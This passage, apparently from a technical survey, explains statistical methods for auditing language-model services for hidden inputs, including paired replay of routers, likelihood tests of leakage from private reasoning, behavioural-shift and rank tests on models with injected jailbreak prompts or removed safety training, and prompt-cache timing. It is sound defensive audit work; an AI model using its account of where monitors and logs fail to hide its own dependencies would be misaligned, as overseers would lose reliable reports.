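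If the auditor draws one dummy per probe with a fair coin, the dummy matches the real value half the time, and the auditor learns nothing from those probes. In the running example, when the two values differ, the real one gives the better prediction 60% of the time. If the auditor bets only on which prediction is better, the test takes about 298 probes on average. Averaging the bet over both possible dummies halves this to 149, close to the optimum of 143. Shaer and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging.

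A bet on prediction errors discards some information, so in theory it should be weaker than the optimal bet of Grünwald and colleagues. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* why it can still do better in practice. The optimal bet requires the true distribution of Y, which the auditor has to approximate with a family of models and estimate from limited data. Both steps slow the growth of the evidence, sometimes by more than discarding information does.

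Reyero-Lobo and colleagues compared the two approaches for weak effects, using a predictor's errors to approximate the optimal bet. Neither approach was always better, but the simpler bet grew faster when the errors with the real hidden input varied sufficiently less than the errors with the dummy. They also derived the best bet for an auditor who looks only at the two errors. This requires estimating how two numbers vary together, which is far easier than estimating the distribution of whole answers.

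### When the auditor doesn't control the coin

A provider may disclose H but not let anyone set it. For example, it might reveal which of two server groups handled each logged call. The auditor can use the same bets if the provider's load balancer assigned calls at random with documented odds. If the assignment depended on the request, the auditor has to estimate those odds, and errors in the estimate can look like a hidden dependence.

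Suppose half of all calls are medical questions. Server group 1 receives 70% of the medical questions and 30% of the others. Medical answers carry cautionary notes 80% of the time and other answers 20% of the time, whichever group handles them, so the server group has no effect. An auditor who assumes every call has a 50% chance of going to group 1 and uses the factors from the table will still see the evidence reach 20 after about 108 calls on average. This false alarm arrives sooner than a true detection would in the running example.

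Smaller errors in the assumed distribution of H matter less. For tests with a fixed sample size, Grünwald and colleagues cite a bound under which the false alarm rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and real distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event. They report that their sequential test is equally robust. If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 51% of the time, the distance over 143 tosses is roughly 10 percentage points, so the bound guarantees only that the false alarm rate is below about 15%.

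The actual increase is usually much smaller, because the bound covers every possible bet, including one designed to exploit the biased coin. The false alarm rate over 143 probes is at most 5.6% with the factors in the table and a system that adds notes to 70% of its answers under both settings. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues make the same criticism of the general bound and derive tighter ones for estimated distributions.

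A method by He and Sutherland avoids dummy values, which is meant to reduce the risk from estimated odds. Like the test by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, it checks for a pattern in the errors left over after predicting H and Y from the logged inputs. It adjusts each bet for the strength of the pattern in past data, so that a weak dependence doesn't make the bets too small to matter. It also caps large losses so that the evidence can't become negative, and lowers every payoff slightly to offset the advantage this gives the auditor.

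The guarantee is exact only if the auditor can calculate how much to lower the payoffs. In practice, He and Sutherland approximate that amount with a normal distribution. An auditor would do better to ask the provider to route a small share of calls at random and record the probabilities used, because the Model-X condition would then hold by design for those calls.

### Running both versions with the same random draws

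If the auditor can control the system's random draws as well as the hidden input H, the test needs far fewer probes. The auditor runs each question twice, once with H and once without, and uses the same draws in both runs. If the rest of the system is also identical, only H can make the answers differ, so a single difference proves that the output depends on H.

In the running example, the answers differ in 20% of pairs, as they did in replays with a known seed, so the auditor needs five pairs on average, or ten runs. Pairing helps very little if the draws in the two runs are independent, because the best bet on which answer has the note then takes about 73 pairs, or 146 runs, roughly as many as the coin toss.

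*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied paired replay to cascades, which are systems that combine cheap and expensive models. A small model answers first, and software called a router then decides whether to pay for a check or for an answer from a larger model. The router should use only the question, the results it has paid for, its remaining budget and the availability of each service. A faulty router might also read the correct answer, or the output of a model it hasn't called, and leave no trace in the log.

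Hu and colleagues repeat each routing decision with the same visible information and random draws, but change one of four families of hidden data:

- the correct answer to the question
- the result of a check that the router hasn't paid for
- the larger model's answer, before the router has paid for it
- the future state of the server queue

If the router makes a different decision before the system has revealed the changed data, it must have used information it shouldn't have had. The replay continues until the system reveals the data or the decisions differ, because a router can read the data early and act on it later.

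They tested the method on deliberately faulty routers. Checks of the log alone caught 99.83% of the faults that left a trace and none of the unlogged reads. Paired replay caught 99.82% of the unlogged reads and raised no false alarms on clean runs. Some dependencies were harder to detect than others:

| How the hidden data affected the routing decision | Detected |
|---|---|
| Directly | 99.86% |
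| Through a single bit calculated from the correct answer | 99.64% |
| Through a summary of an unseen answer | 99.52% |
| After a delay | 99.51% |
| Only when two hidden inputs changed together | 99.29% |
| At random, with a set probability | 97.46% |

When it changed one family at a time, the method detected none of the dependencies that required two changes. The 99.29% came from changing families jointly. The same problem can affect any test that switches a hidden input on or off. An auditor who tests stored memory and a system prompt separately might find no effect from either, even though the prompt tells the model to use the memory. With ten possible hidden inputs, there are already 45 pairs to test.

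An auditor can also miss a hidden input by chance if the input acts at random. If it changes the result in a share q of replayed pairs, the probability of missing it in n independent pairs is (1 − q)^n. If q is 20%, 14 pairs give a 95% chance of at least one difference. If q is 1%, the auditor needs 299. Each pair has to use fresh random draws or a different question, because repeating a pair with the same draws gives the same result.

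Setting the same seed at the start of both runs isn't enough to control the draws, because one extra draw in either run puts all the later ones out of step. Hu and colleagues therefore tie each draw to the request, the stage of the decision and the draw's position. When they used independent draws instead, 7.86% of clean pairs diverged, so a single difference would not have shown that the output depended on the hidden input.

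These results are strong partly because Hu and colleagues generated each model's answer once and stored it, so only the routing decision could change. A paired replay of a language model's complete answer would have to hold much more of the system fixed. The researchers also trusted the software that recorded the runs, and injected most of the faults themselves. The full audit detected 99.22% of 128 faults from the public histories of eight software projects, compared with 78.12% for the log alone.

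### Accidental differences

When a language model's hidden input is changed, a single difference in the output is proof of dependence only if runs with the same hidden input always agree. *AUDITA* (2026), an audit method for systems of several cooperating AI agents, reports exact re-runs of open models with up to 72 billion parameters, using a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and serial replay on one type of chip. However, a test at temperature zero can miss a hidden input's effect, because an input that makes another word more likely changes the answer only if that word becomes the most likely one.

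When re-runs don't agree exactly, the auditor can include sham pairs, in which the hidden input is the same both times. A coin toss decides whether each pair is real or sham, and the auditor uses the Model-X bet to test whether real pairs differ more often than sham pairs. If 1% of sham pairs and 20% of real pairs differ, the test takes about 52 pairs on average. This test avoids the weakness of replay on a trusted copy because it requires no assumption about how often outputs differ by accident. An auditor who was confident that at most 1% of sham pairs differ could instead use the bets from the previous section and finish after about ten pairs.

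The table shows the cost of each approach in the running example. The figures are calculated and ignore overshoot.

| What the auditor compares | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| Single answers, with a coin toss before each | 143 |
| Pairs of answers with independent random draws | 146 |
| Pairs with shared draws, when 1% of sham pairs differ | 104 |
| Pairs with shared draws, when sham pairs never differ | 10 |
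| The model's own probabilities, when re-runs are exact | 2 |

### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

The last row of the table requires the auditor to have access to the probabilities that the model calculates before it picks a word. The auditor then sees 70% in one run and 50% in the other, and sampling randomness no longer matters.

*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) uses this approach to test whether private reasoning stays private. The test system is a 7-billion-parameter language model that plays two roles. A proposer reasons privately and then makes a public statement, and a verifier does the same in response. In some versions of the model, a mask blocks the verifier from reading the proposer's private text directly.

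The test replaces the proposer's private reasoning with reasoning from another example. It keeps the public statement and the verifier's original response word for word, and measures how much less likely that response becomes:

shift = average loss per token with the replacement − average loss per token with the original

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token. A positive shift means the original private reasoning made the response more likely.

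Lorup reports a positive influence in 54.4% of tests without the mask and 13.6% with it. The average shifts were 0.068 and 0.022 nats per token, respectively. Shifts add up across tokens, so a shift of 0.068 makes a 100-token response about 900 times less likely, and a shift of 0.022 makes it about nine times less likely.

Simpler tests failed on the same model. Lorup planted canaries (random strings or absurd claims) in the private reasoning and checked whether the verifier repeated them. It never did, even without the mask, when it could read them. Models trained to follow instructions often ignore irrelevant text, so an auditor who plants a canary in a hidden memory and never sees it again has learned very little about whether the model reads that memory. The switch should change something relevant to the model's task.

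Looking for shared phrases gave the opposite error. Among masked cases, 84% contained a matching run of four words or symbols, mostly because both roles had worked out the same equations from the same problem. After Lorup removed phrases that appeared in the prompt or in public statements, the match rates were 64% without the mask and 54% with it, too close to be of much use.

The first version of the likelihood test also had a flaw. If the replacement reasoning is longer or shorter than the original, every later token shifts position, which can change the model's probabilities even if the model has no access to the replaced text. Lorup corrected this by using replacements of exactly the same length. An output that depends on the length of a hidden text does depend on a hidden input, but an auditor who wants to know whether the content matters should compare an instruction with neutral text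 of equal length, rather than with no text.

The correction also makes the main comparison less certain. Lorup gives a length-matched figure for the masked model but none for the 54.4% without the mask, so position could explain part of the gap. The percentage is also a weak measure, because random shifts centred on zero would be positive about half the time.

A larger, more convincing experiment used three masked versions of the model, length-matched replacements and 13,734 comparisons. Only shifts above 0.05 nats per token counted as influence. The proposer's private reasoning influenced the verifier in 23.6% to 39.3% of cases. The verifier's private reasoning influenced the proposer in 2.3% to 7.0% of cases, but most of those comparisons relied on an artificial continuation of the conversation.

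The mask blocked the verifier from reading the private reasoning directly, but the verifier could still read the internal states that the model builds while processing the public statement, and these also reflect the private reasoning before it. When Lorup cut the connections from the private text to the public statement, the shift was exactly zero in all 13,734 comparisons. A log could therefore reproduce the public conversation perfectly and still omit something that affected the response. All three versions came from the same line of training, so the rates may be quite different in other models.

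Similar experiments on AI agents suggest that the effect of a hidden input depends heavily on the task. The figures are provisional because they come from a web draft that names no author. In one experiment, an agent with several tools kept notes in an unlogged scratchpad. Removing the notes, with everything visible held fixed, changed the agent's probabilities of choosing each tool by 0.0163 bits on planning tasks (95% confidence interval 0.0124 to 0.0208), but the most likely tool stayed the same. On calculator tasks, the measured change was zero.

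A second experiment split the work between two agents. A worker read a question and wrote a private report, and a controller that saw only the report chose between a calculator and a search tool. Replacing the report with one about the opposite type of question changed the controller's choices by 0.901 bits, out of a possible 1 bit. Removing the report's content changed them by 0.358 bits, and swapping in a report on another question of the same type changed them by 0.084 bits. A large effect was expected because the controller had no other information, but the size of the measured effect depended heavily on the choice of replacement.

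The draft measures these changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals I(Y;H|X) when a fair coin decides whether to make the change. The figures can therefore be converted into the number of probes an auditor needs. An auditor who saw only the chosen tools and bet optimally would need about 265 probes on average to detect the scratchpad on planning tasks, but only about five to detect the swapped report. With calculator tasks alone, the auditor could continue indefinitely without detecting the scratchpad.

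## Comparing live outputs when the hidden input is unknown

An outside auditor can often only send queries and read the answers, with no trusted copy of the model and no way to turn the hidden input on or off. One option is to send the same logged input in situations where the hidden input may differ, such as from two accounts, and test whether the answers follow the same distribution. Another is to repeat one question many times and test whether the order of the answers is random, as it should be if each call starts afresh.

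### Two accounts, one question

Statisticians call the first design a two-sample test. Suppose the auditor has one account with a long history and one that is new and empty. Each round has four steps:

1. The auditor picks a question and prepares identical requests for both accounts, with the same settings and in fresh sessions.
2. A coin toss decides which account sends its request first, and the other follows at once.
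3. The auditor scores both answers and multiplies the evidence by a factor that depends on the two scores.
4. The auditor uses the new pair to improve the next bet, then stops or starts another round.

If the account makes no difference, the same two answers would have been just as likely with the accounts swapped. As in the previous section, the coin toss ensures this even if the system changes during the test or the question changes from round to round.

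The factor can take the form that Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*:

factor = 1 + φ(score from account 1) − φ(score from account 2)

This extends the bet that Chugg and colleagues used to compare two groups' average scores. It replaces the stake and the raw score with a function φ, whose values stay between −1/2 and 1/2. A neural network learns φ from earlier rounds only, and φ is high for scores that have been more common in account 1.

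In the running example, suppose an unrecorded instruction reaches only account 1, so 70% of its answers carry a cautionary note, compared with 50% in account 2. The best φ is 0.2 for a note and −0.2 for no note. The factor is then 1.4 if only account 1's answer has a note, 0.6 if only account 2's does, and 1 if the answers agree. With this φ, the test takes about 73 pairs, or 146 queries, the same as switching the instruction on and off with independent random draws, because the choice of account now acts as the switch. (This and the other figures for the running example are calculated, not measured.)

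### The behavioural-shift audit

Richter and colleagues imagined a regulator who certifies a model, later poses as a customer, and checks whether the deployed model still behaves the same. They fine-tuned three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B, to remove their safety training, and saved 10 versions of each. An automated service scored the toxicity of the models' answers, and the network updated its bet after every 100 samples.

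With an alpha of 5% and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, even when they were the ones closest to the original. Versions that had changed more could be detected with fewer samples. When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 4% over 4,000 samples, although they repeated this only 24 times.

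The test also has a tolerance, ε, so it can ignore small differences. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average gap in φ that any permitted network could produce. Their null hypothesis is that this distance is at most ε, and they divide every factor by e^ε to keep the bet fair. They tried tolerances from 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself under different sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less. At the lower tolerances, the test detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, but it consistently failed to reject the null hypothesis at the higher ones.

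For translation, they set ε at about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples added. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23 8B, a much better translator, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. This tolerance would suit a developer, but not an auditor looking for hidden inputs. A log might omit examples added to a prompt, and the auditor would have agreed in advance to treat a change of that size as harmless.

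A tolerance also slows detection of larger effects. In the running example, an ε of 0.0038 raises the average number of pairs needed for detection from 73 to about 80. With an ε of 0.076, the evidence shrinks on average and the auditor will probably never reject, even though the distance between the accounts can be almost 0.2.

The audit detects only changes in the behaviour it scores. For example, an instruction to recommend one company's products may not change a toxicity score. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, that may not appear in general testing.

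### Ranking one answer against many

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence on hidden instructions. The test sends each prompt once to the live service and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model. The copy then scores every answer by the average rank of the answer's tokens in its list of likely next tokens. If the live model matches the copy, the live answer's score is equally likely to take any place among the local answers' scores, so its places should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test checks for this even spread after 100 prompts.

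Zhu and colleagues added three jailbreak prompts, which push a model to ignore its safety rules, to two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They varied the share of calls with the hidden prompt from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over all shares. The average was 86% to 90%, compared with 39% to 64% for weights rounded to 4 bits and 5% to 13% for 8 bits. A test would average 89% if it always detected a prompt present in more than about 11% of calls and never detected a rarer one. But jailbreak prompts change answers drastically, and a mild instruction would be harder to detect.

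The replay studies contain no such experiment. This test also needs a trusted copy of the model, so it works only for models whose weights are public. An auditor without a copy could rank an answer from one account among answers from another by a score that doesn't require the model's probabilities, such as length.

The rank test fixes the number of prompts in advance. To stop early, the auditor can use the factor that Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) developed in *SLICE*. It compares the score of one answer with the scores of K fresh comparison answers:

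factor = (K + 1) × score of the tested answer / sum of all K + 1 scores

If all the answers come from the same distribution, each has the same expected share of the total, so the expected factor is 1. This holds for any positive score the auditor fixes beforehand, even a poor one. Cortinovis and colleagues draw the comparison answers from a simulator and tried the method on a partly synthetic audit of model routing with real model replies. An auditor with two live accounts can get the comparison answers from the second account instead, if the tested call is placed at random among the comparison calls.

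Extra comparison answers help when the auditor can send only a few queries from the suspected account, perhaps because it belongs to someone who complained. In the running example, with one comparison answer per probe, the test needs 73 probes from each account. With nine, it needs about 40 from the suspected account but more than 360 from the other. Even knowing the reference distribution exactly would reduce the 40 only to 36.

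### Testing the order of the answers

The second design needs only one account. The auditor repeats a question in sessions that are supposed to be independent, recording A for an answer with a note and B for one without. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally likely. Independent answers from an unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but state left by earlier calls can produce runs of the same letter.

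Betting on the next answer doesn't work here. The auditor doesn't know the normal rate of A's, so the bet has to be fair at every rate. If an answer of A multiplied the evidence by more than 1, evidence would build up against a system that always answers A, even though that sequence is exchangeable. The same applies to B, so neither answer can increase the evidence. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) proves this for every bet of this kind.

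Saha and Ramdas (2023) solved the problem in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* by taking the answers two at a time:

1. The software collects the next two answers and tells the bettor what they are, but not which came first.
2. If they are the same, there is no bet.
3. If one is A and the other is B, the bettor uses earlier answers to estimate the probability of each order.
4. The software reveals the order, and the evidence is multiplied by twice the probability that the bettor gave to it.

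If the sequence is exchangeable, AB and BA are equally likely whatever the overall rate of A's, so the bet is fair. The auditor may stop only after a complete pair, because looking at the first answer would reveal the pair's order. The method also works for numerical observations such as answer lengths.

Suppose a faulty cache makes the system tend to repeat itself, so that A follows A 70% of the time and follows B only 30% of the time. Half of all answers are still A. After an A, the next two answers are AB with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% and BA with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. So when the pair after an A contains both letters, AB is the right guess 70% of the time, and the factors are again 1.4 and 0.6. Only 30% of pairs contain both letters, so the test takes about 121 pairs, or 243 probes, plus some to learn the pattern. Saha and Ramdas proved that, for this kind of dependence, the loss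 from having to learn the pattern disappears in the long run.

Pairing neighbouring answers works poorly when the hidden input changes slowly. If an instruction switches on after the 200th call and stays on, the two answers in almost every pair come from the same distribution, so neither order is more likely. The auditor can instead pair an answer from the morning with one from the afternoon and bet on which is which. This amounts to a two-sample test between two times of day, so it takes about 73 pairs in the running example.

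Some hidden states never change during a session. For example, a router might pick one of two servers at the start and use it for the whole session. The answers within that session are exchangeable, so no test of their order will reveal the router's choice. Saha and Ramdas point out that, in general, one cannot tell from a single sequence whether data are independent or merely exchangeable. The auditor has to open several sessions and compare their answers.

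### Hidden inputs that neither design can detect

Comparing accounts can't reveal an instruction that the provider adds to every call. The order of the answers carries no information about it either, so no number of probes will reveal it.

An instruction that comes and goes can be just as hard to detect. Suppose the provider adds it to a random tenth of calls, independently each time and in every account. The chance of a note is then

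0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.52

Each answer is an independent draw with this probability, so the sequence is exchangeable. An auditor who knew the normal rate was 50% could detect the shift, but the growth rate would be only 0.0008 nats per probe, so the test would take about 3,700 probes on average. If one account were free of the instruction, the auditor could compare the two accounts without knowing the normal rate, but would need about 15,000 probes.

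| How the hidden instruction varies | Comparing two accounts | Testing the order within one session |
|---|---|---|
| Present in every call | Misses it | Misses it |
| Present in a random tenth of calls | Misses it | Misses it |
| Present in one account only | Can detect it | Misses it |
| Set at random once per session | Can detect it over several sessions | Misses it |
| Switched on partway through, for everyone | Misses it if the calls alternate between accounts | Can detect it by pairing early answers with late ones |
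| Dependent on the previous call | Misses it if both accounts behave alike | Can detect it |

When the baseline is known, the number of probes needed also depends heavily on how distinctive the affected answers are. Suppose the instruction makes the model use a phrase that otherwise appears in one answer in 1,000. If the instruction is present in a tenth of calls, the auditor needs only about 12 probes on average. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this to detect model substitution, scoring how surprising each answer is under the claimed model. When a substitute served 10% of calls, the method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

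The overall rate of notes isn't enough to tell how many calls are affected either. A rate of 52% could come from an instruction in 10% of calls that raises the chance of a note to 70%, or from one in 5% of calls that raises it to 90%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) faces the same problem in identifying models from the biases in their answers when asked for random numbers or strings. It estimates the share of calls sent to another model to within 4 percentage points, but only for substitutes whose answers were already sampled. For an unknown substitute, it gives only a lower limit on that share.

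### State that shows in response times

Response times can reveal state left by earlier requests, even if the text looks the same. Many providers cache the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, which shortens the wait for the first token.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user's prompts could speed up responses to another user. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. In one procedure, one user sent a prompt up to 25 times, and then a second user sent a prompt that began with the same 95% of the text. In the other, a user sent a completely new prompt. They collected 250 response times from each procedure in random order and tested whether responses were faster in the first.

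Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at 8. Seven of these shared a cache among all their customers, so one customer's request changed how quickly the system answered another's. A log of the second customer's request alone would not explain the difference. After Gu and colleagues reported their results, at least five providers made changes.

The test used a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 million and a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor could make it sequential by pairing one response time from each procedure and using the two-sample bet, since response times can serve as scores.

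Gu and colleagues created the hidden input with their own earlier requests, so they could vary it without the provider's help. An auditor can do the same for other kinds of carried-over state. Before each probe, the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to mention some fact in a separate session, then tests whether the later answer depends on the toss. This test has the same guarantee as the experiments in the previous section, but it covers only state the auditor can create.

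Timing can miss a cache that exists. DeepSeek had documented its caching and reported it in each response, yet Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. A faster response also doesn't prove that the cache affects the answer, because reusing the calculations should in theory leave the output unchanged. In practice, OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, usually gave slightly different numbers when the prompt came from the cache. The differences were about 0.0001 or less. Gu and colleagues suggested that the provider might store the cached calculations at lower precision. They didn't test whether such differences change the words of a chat model.

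### Finding the cause of a difference

When a test rejects, the auditor knows that the outputs differ between the situations compared, but not why. Any of a model update, a different server, heavy load or a stored memory can raise the share of answers with a note from 50% to 70%.

Unexplained differences are common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked first-token probabilities at hundreds of live services and found dozens of unexplained shifts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) made similar monitoring possible from the returned text alone, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next-best text-only method. Cheaper monitoring will find more shifts for auditors to explain. Comparing providers is even less informative. Zhang and colleagues found differences in 14 of 15 pairs of services that offered the same model, and attributed them to rounded weights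 and different kernels.

A detected difference can also have a trivial cause. One of the older tests that Zhu and colleagues tried for comparison flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, while their own test flagged it in only 19%. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer, and the older test compared the texts character by character. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the older test's detection rate fell to 21%.

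To separate the possible causes, the auditor changes one circumstance at a time and checks whether the difference changes with it.

| Possible cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Alternate between the accounts over several days | Both accounts change at the same time |
| Routing | Compare several new accounts that have no history | Accounts that should be identical differ, or one account differs between sessions |
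| Load | Repeat the comparison at busy and quiet hours, and record response times | The difference depends on the hour |
| Personalisation | Give a new account the same history as the old one | The new account begins to answer like the old one |
| Formatting | Compare the raw requests and answers | The difference disappears when spacing and layout match |

The auditor should first compare new, empty accounts with each other. If their outputs already differ, a difference between an old account and a new one is weak evidence of personalisation. The auditor should also use several accounts of each kind, because a single pair may differ just because different servers handled the requests. Chance is a much less likely explanation when ten old accounts all differ from ten new ones in the same way.

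Alternating between accounts separates personalisation from a general update, but it won't show when the update happened. That requires a test that detects the start of a change, such as the one in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). If the provider announced an update around when the outputs changed, the update is a more likely explanation than a hidden instruction, but a hidden instruction could have been added in the same release. The auditor can check by querying the old version, if the provider still offers it.

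Gu and colleagues used controls of this kind to find out who shared a cache. They sent both requests from one user, then from two users in the same organisation, then from users in different organisations. For Anthropic's and OpenAI's chat models, the effect appeared within an organisation but not between organisations, which matched the companies' documentation.

Causes can also act together. For example, a provider might send heavy users to a cheaper model. Copying an old account's history to a new one would then reproduce the difference even though the model receives no stored memory. If the service lets users clear their memory without deleting the account, the auditor can run the previous section's coin-toss experiment with the memory either in place or cleared, restoring it after each probe. A difference between these two conditions points to the memory itself. If the accounts still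 differ when both memories are empty, that points to routing or some other setting tied to the account.

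## Choosing the next probe from the results so far

Most of the tests so far repeat one question. An auditor with many possible questions can also use the answers to decide what to ask next. If a question about medicines gives a suspicious result, for example, the next probe can be about medicines too. In a conventional test, chasing suspicious results like this can raise the false alarm rate. A betting test avoids the problem, as long as the auditor settles both the question and the bet before the answer arrives. (The figures for invented examples below are calculated, not measured.)

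### Why steering is safe

Suppose the reference distribution puts a cautionary note in 50% of answers to one question and 10% of answers to another. Before each probe, the auditor looks at all the earlier answers, picks a question and writes down a factor for each possible answer. For the first question the factors might be 1.4 and 0.6, as before. For the second, a bet that a hidden instruction doubles the rate to 20% gives 0.2/0.1 = 2 for a note and 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for no note. If nothing is hidden, the average factor is 1 for both questions, so the bet is fair no matter which one the auditor picks or why. Ville's inequality requires only that each factor has an expected value of at most 1, given everything seen so far. The false alarm rate therefore stays at or below alpha even if the auditor follows a hunch, lets another language model choose the questions, or gives up on a question after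 two uninformative answers.

The reference must still be correct for the calls the auditor makes, so each probe needs a fresh session. Otherwise, the earlier questions become part of the input. In experiments that use a coin toss instead of a reference, the auditor must choose the question before tossing the coin.

### Two ways to lose the guarantee

Choosing the bet after seeing the answer invalidates the test. An auditor who bets on a note whenever one has arrived, and against one whenever it hasn't, multiplies the evidence by 1.4 every time, so it passes 20 after nine probes whatever the system does. Few auditors would do this openly, but deciding which feature of an answer to score after seeing the answer has the same effect.

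The second is to discard unhelpful probes. Suppose that whenever an answer has no note, the auditor repeats the question once and records only the second answer. With nothing hidden, 75% of the recorded answers then carry a note, rather than 50%. The average factor is 1.2, and the evidence reaches 20 after about 36 calls on average. An auditor may ignore a call that failed because of a lost connection only if the failure was unrelated to what the answer would have been.

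Discarding whole questions is just as harmful. If an auditor runs a separate test on each of ten questions and reports only the strongest result, the chance of a false alarm rises from at most 5% to between 31% and 40%. The auditor may stop asking a question at any time but must still count the money already lost on it.

### Ten questions, one of which reveals the instruction

Suppose 50% of answers to each of ten questions include a note, and an unrecorded instruction raises that share to 70% for only one of the questions. An auditor who knew which question was affected would need about 36 calls on average. An auditor who rotates through all ten would need about 364, because only one call in ten provides any evidence.

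Even 364 calls would be enough only if the auditor asked all ten questions but bet only on the revealing one. An auditor who uses the factors 1.4 and 0.6 for every question gains an average of 0.082 nats on the revealing question and loses an average of 0.087 on each of the others, so the evidence shrinks on average. The auditor can instead split the money equally among ten accounts, let each account bet only on its own question, and use the total in all ten as the evidence. Because the revealing question's account starts with a tenth of the money, it has to grow by a factor of 200 instead of 20, which takes 64 calls to that question, or 644 calls in rotation.

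A simple learning rule does much better. The auditor always asks the question whose account holds the most money, breaking ties at random.

1. All ten accounts start at 0.1, so the auditor picks a question at random, say the fourth.
2. The answer carries a note. The fourth account grows to 0.14, the highest, and the auditor asks the fourth question again.
3. This time there is no note. The account falls to 0.084, and the auditor moves to one of the nine questions that still have 0.1.
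4. The auditor continues in this way until the total reaches 20.

The auditor switches away from an unaffected question after about four answers on average. The revealing question's account can also fall by chance, and it drops below its starting value at some point in about 72% of audits. The auditor then switches to other questions, but returns once their accounts have fallen further, which they eventually do. On average, the auditor makes about 65 calls with the revealing question and 105 with the other nine.

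| How the auditor chooses questions | Average number of calls |
|---|---|
| Asks only the revealing question, already knowing which it is | 36 |
| Asks the question whose account holds the most money | 170 |
| Rotates, but bets only on the revealing question | 364 |
| Rotates, with the money split among ten accounts | 644 |

If nothing is hidden, all the accounts tend to shrink and the auditor keeps switching among the ten questions. The auditor can't use this rule to find a revealing question that isn't on the list.

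### Chernoff's rule

The statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a more general way to choose experiments in 1959. He considered two competing hypotheses, and later researchers extended his method to longer lists. The auditor needs a finite list of hypotheses and of probes, and has to know how likely each answer is for every combination of the two. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, describe the steps:

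1. Find the hypothesis that makes the answers so far most likely.
2. For each possible mix of probes, calculate how quickly the answers would separate this hypothesis from its nearest rival, the one that is hardest to rule out with that mix.
3. Choose the mix with the highest rate of separation, and draw the next probe from it at random.
4. Stop when the leading hypothesis makes the answers sufficiently more likely than every rival does.

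If i is the leading hypothesis, j a rival and q(u) the share of probe u in the mix, the auditor chooses q to maximise

the smallest value, over all rivals j, of the sum over u of q(u) × D(i, j, u)

Here D(i, j, u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that hypotheses i and j predict for probe u.

The example has eleven hypotheses: either nothing is hidden, or the instruction affects one of the ten questions. Suppose the answers so far favour the hypothesis that it affects the fourth question. The hardest alternative to rule out is that nothing is hidden, and only the fourth question can distinguish the two, so the auditor asks only that question. If the answers favour the hypothesis that nothing is hidden, the ten alternatives are equally hard to rule out, and each can be tested only with a different question. The auditor then does best to give each question a tenth of the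 calls.

Chernoff's rule minimises the average number of probes in the limit as the allowed probability of error approaches zero. Nitinawarat and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version does this under every hypothesis at once. In the example, the leading term is the same 36 calls that an auditor needs when the right question is known, because the share of calls used to find that question becomes negligible in the limit. But at an alpha of 5%, the simple rule with ten accounts takes nearly five times as many calls as an auditor who knows the question. At an alpha of one in a million, it takes about 300 calls, compared with 168 for that auditor.

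The auditor also has to be careful with the stopping rule, because the leading hypothesis is the one that has done best so far, and comparing it with the null hypothesis alone repeats the mistake of reporting the best of ten tests. In their version with strict limits on each kind of error, Nitinawarat and colleagues raised the threshold in proportion to the number of rival hypotheses. Splitting the money into ten accounts has the same effect. An auditor can also choose the probes with Chernoff's rule and measure the evidence with ordinary bets.

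### Forced exploration

Chernoff's original proof assumes that every probe separates every pair of hypotheses at least slightly. This assumption fails in the example, where nine of the ten questions give the same answers with and without the instruction, and it will fail in most real audits. The rule bases the choice of probe on which hypothesis is leading, regardless of how reliable the lead is. After only a few answers the leading hypothesis is often wrong, so the auditor may choose uninformative probes. Nitinawarat and colleagues warn that the auditor might then find the true hypothesis too slowly, or not at all.

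A cruder rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditor asks each of the ten questions once, then always asks the one with the highest share of answers containing a note. The revealing question's first answer has a 30% chance of containing no note, which gives the question a share of zero. Some other question's first answer will almost certainly have contained a note, so that question's share will always stay above zero. In about 30% of audits, the auditor therefore never asks the revealing question again.

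The remedy is to choose a probe completely at random from time to time, ignoring the results so far. In Nitinawarat and colleagues' version, the gaps between these forced choices grow exponentially. If each gap is about 1.5 times as long as the last, the auditor makes 12 forced choices in the first 100 calls and 6 in the next 900. Their proof requires a ratio closer to 1, which makes forced choices more frequent, but their share of calls still falls towards zero.

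### What stopping early and choosing probes each save

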